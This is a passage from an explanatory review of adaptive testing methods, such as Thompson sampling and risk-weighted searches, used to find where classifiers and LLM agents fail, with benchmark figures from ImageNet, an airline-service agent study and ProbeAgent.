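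When many tasks are untried, though, Thompson sampling explores heavily. With ten untried tasks instead of one, the chance of repeating A falls from 60% to 7%, since at least one of the ten random draws is likely to be high. A small budget could run out before the search returned to A.

### Finding a classifier's weakest class

In *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020) had already used Thompson sampling to test classifiers. They grouped items by predicted category and looked for the category with the lowest accuracy. Each category started with a Beta distribution centred on the classifier's average confidence and given the weight of only two labels. At each step, they drew an accuracy for every category from its distribution, labelled a random item from the category with the lowest draw, and updated that category's distribution.

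On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the search needed labels for 9.3% of the 50,000 test images to identify the weakest category reliably, while random labelling needed 96.9%. Using the classifier's confidence without choosing where to label hardly helped (94.7%), so the reduction came from that choice. On DBpedia, a text collection with 14 categories on which the classifier was 99% accurate, the search needed more labels than random labelling (11.6% compared with 8.0%).

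Like the 2017 bandit, the method divides the pool into groups, but Ji and colleagues found Thompson sampling more reliably efficient than upper-confidence-bound rules. Their groups are coarser than failure patterns. In the hospital's case, the search might show that "no collapsed lung" is the less accurate prediction, but it would not reveal that the errors involve patients without chest drains.

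### Fifty trials of an airline agent

In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) apply Thompson sampling to tasks whose outcome varies between runs. An agent built on GPT-4o handled 70 airline-service tasks, such as booking a flight or changing a reservation, while a second copy of GPT-4o played the customer. Fifty tasks came from a public benchmark and the other 20 were added. The researchers recorded 824 trials, between 6 and 17 per task, and simulated each search by revealing the outcomes one at a time.

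Each task has a fixed impact score for how much a failure would matter: 5 if the task involves an irreversible action, 4 if it changes a booking and requires payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 for looking up information. The goal of the search is to maximise the total impact of the failures it observes. At each step it draws a failure rate for every task, multiplies it by the task's impact score, and runs the task with the highest product.

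The full version also estimates failure rates for tasks it hasn't tried. After every trial, it fits a logistic regression to all results so far, using 17 features of the task description, such as the number of passengers and whether the task involves a date change. If the regression predicts a failure probability p for a task, the distribution becomes

Beta(1 + 2p + failures, 1 + 2(1 − p) + passes)

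The prediction therefore counts as two extra trials. An untried task with p = 0.8 starts with a mean of 0.65, and one with p = 0.1 starts at 0.30. Once a task has ten trials of its own, the prediction has little effect.

The comparison includes uniform allocation, which cycles through the tasks without using earlier results, and two simple rules. Both rules pick a task at random 10% of the time. Otherwise, one runs the task with the highest observed failure rate, and the other runs the task with the highest failure rate multiplied by impact. The oracle is given the outcome of every recorded trial in advance, so no real search could match it. The table shows the results for 50 trials, with the middle columns calculated from the published costs and totals.

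| Method | Failures found | Average impact per failure | Share of the oracle's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | about 22 | 2.9 | 25% |
| Observed failure rate | about 42 | 4.0 | 67% |
| Impact × observed failure rate | about 42 | 4.9 | 82% |
| Thompson sampling without features | about 41 | 4.9 | 82% |
| Thompson sampling with features | about 44 | 4.9 | 86% |

Following observed failures nearly doubles the number found, and considering impact directs the search to more serious ones. These two steps account for most of the gain over uniform allocation. Using the features finds about two more failures, and Thompson sampling without them does no better than the simple rule. Uniform allocation used 34% of its trials on the 24 tasks that did not fail in any recorded run, compared with 3% for the full method.

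### How the best balance changes with the budget

The next table gives the share of the oracle's total at larger budgets.

| Method | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | 25% | 26% | 37% | 81% |
| Observed failure rate | 67% | 76% | 70% | 99.9% |
| Impact × observed failure rate | 82% | 81% | 83% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling without features | 82% | 78% | 90% | 99.7% |
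| Thompson sampling with features | 86% | 80% | 90% | 99.7% |

The features help significantly only at 50 and 100 trials, when most tasks have few results of their own. They reduce the need for exploration by helping to predict which untried tasks are likely to fail. At 100 and 150 trials, however, the simple rule with impact was slightly ahead of the full method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

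At 300 and 500 trials, both versions of Thompson sampling clearly beat the simple rule, and the features no longer matter. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury attribute the rule's weaker results to its fixed 10% of random picks, which continue however much data has been collected. The rule probably also does worse because a task that passes its first trial has an observed failure rate of zero, which puts it behind every task that has ever failed. With 70 tasks, a random pick returns to it about once in 700 trials. A task that fails half the time has an even chance of passing its first trial and being ranked this low, whereas Thompson sampling can still choose it over tasks that have failed.

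By 700 trials, the differences between the adaptive methods have almost vanished, because any method that uses most of the 824 trials will find nearly all the recorded failures.

As on dataset 10 in the 2023 experiments, exploration took longer to pay off than following early leads.

### How far the airline results carry over

All the results come from one kind of service task. The 30 simulated searches per method reshuffle the same 824 trials, so the significance tests don't show whether the ranking would hold for other tasks. Task features may also be less informative elsewhere. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used difficulty ratings and subject areas to rank a failed run above a successful one 83% of the time on one benchmark. On two others, where they used the text and source of software problems, they did so only about 60% of the time.

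GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and the published totals imply that about 43% of its trials failed. A stronger agent would give the search fewer early failures to follow, and it might also be more consistent. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), which tests models on diagnosing faults in computer systems, replacing a weaker model with a stronger one cut the share of cases solved on only some of three runs from 32–36% to 7–8%. But the Terminal-Bench results show that strong models can still be very inconsistent on difficult tasks.

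The method treats every task as a separate arm, apart from the shared regression. Ten failed cancellations can raise the predictions for other cancellations through the features, but the search cannot represent that the ten failed for the same reason.

### Failing tasks and failure patterns

The objective gives full credit each time the same task fails. Ten failures of one task with impact 5 score 50, while one failure each of ten tasks with impact 4 scores 40. Bansal and Weld objected to rewarding near-duplicate errors, and here the repeated errors come from the same task.

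Maji and Ghose Chowdhury don't report how many distinct failing tasks each method found, but the number may have been small. Nearly all of the 44 failures that the full method found had an impact of 5, and the oracle's totals imply that the 824 trials contain only 70 to 85 such failures. At about 12 trials per task, about seven tasks that always fail could account for all 70 to 85.

Repeated failures establish that a task is unreliable, which a single failure can't, but they don't show that the agent would fail on similar tasks. The task might have an unusual difficulty, or its automatic checker might require something the instructions never mention. A broken checker could make a task fail on every run, and the search would reward returning to it.

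*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an error extends beyond one task. Suppose an agent adds up figures from a spreadsheet but stops before saving the report. A language model proposes a cause, such as forgetting to deliver the file after finishing the calculation. The system then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the setting, for example a database query with a different file format. It runs the same agent on them, and another language model judges whether the same error recurs. Repeats within one sibling count once. The error counts as recurring behaviour if there are at least three siblings and it appears in at least two-thirds of them.

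Of the 119 explanations that reached this stage, 25 had too few siblings to judge. For the other 94, the error recurred in no sibling in 48 cases, in too few siblings in 26, and in enough to meet the criterion for a recurring behaviour in 20 (about one in five).

The verdicts are less certain for errors that occur on few runs. If an agent makes a mistake on 10% of runs when the trigger is present, three runs on each of three siblings will miss it 39% of the time. Some of the 48 errors that never recurred could therefore belong to real patterns. To tell these from one-off failures, a search would need to decide how to divide its trials between testing more siblings and running each sibling more times. Neither the airline method's objective nor a fixed number of runs per sibling is designed to optimise that division.
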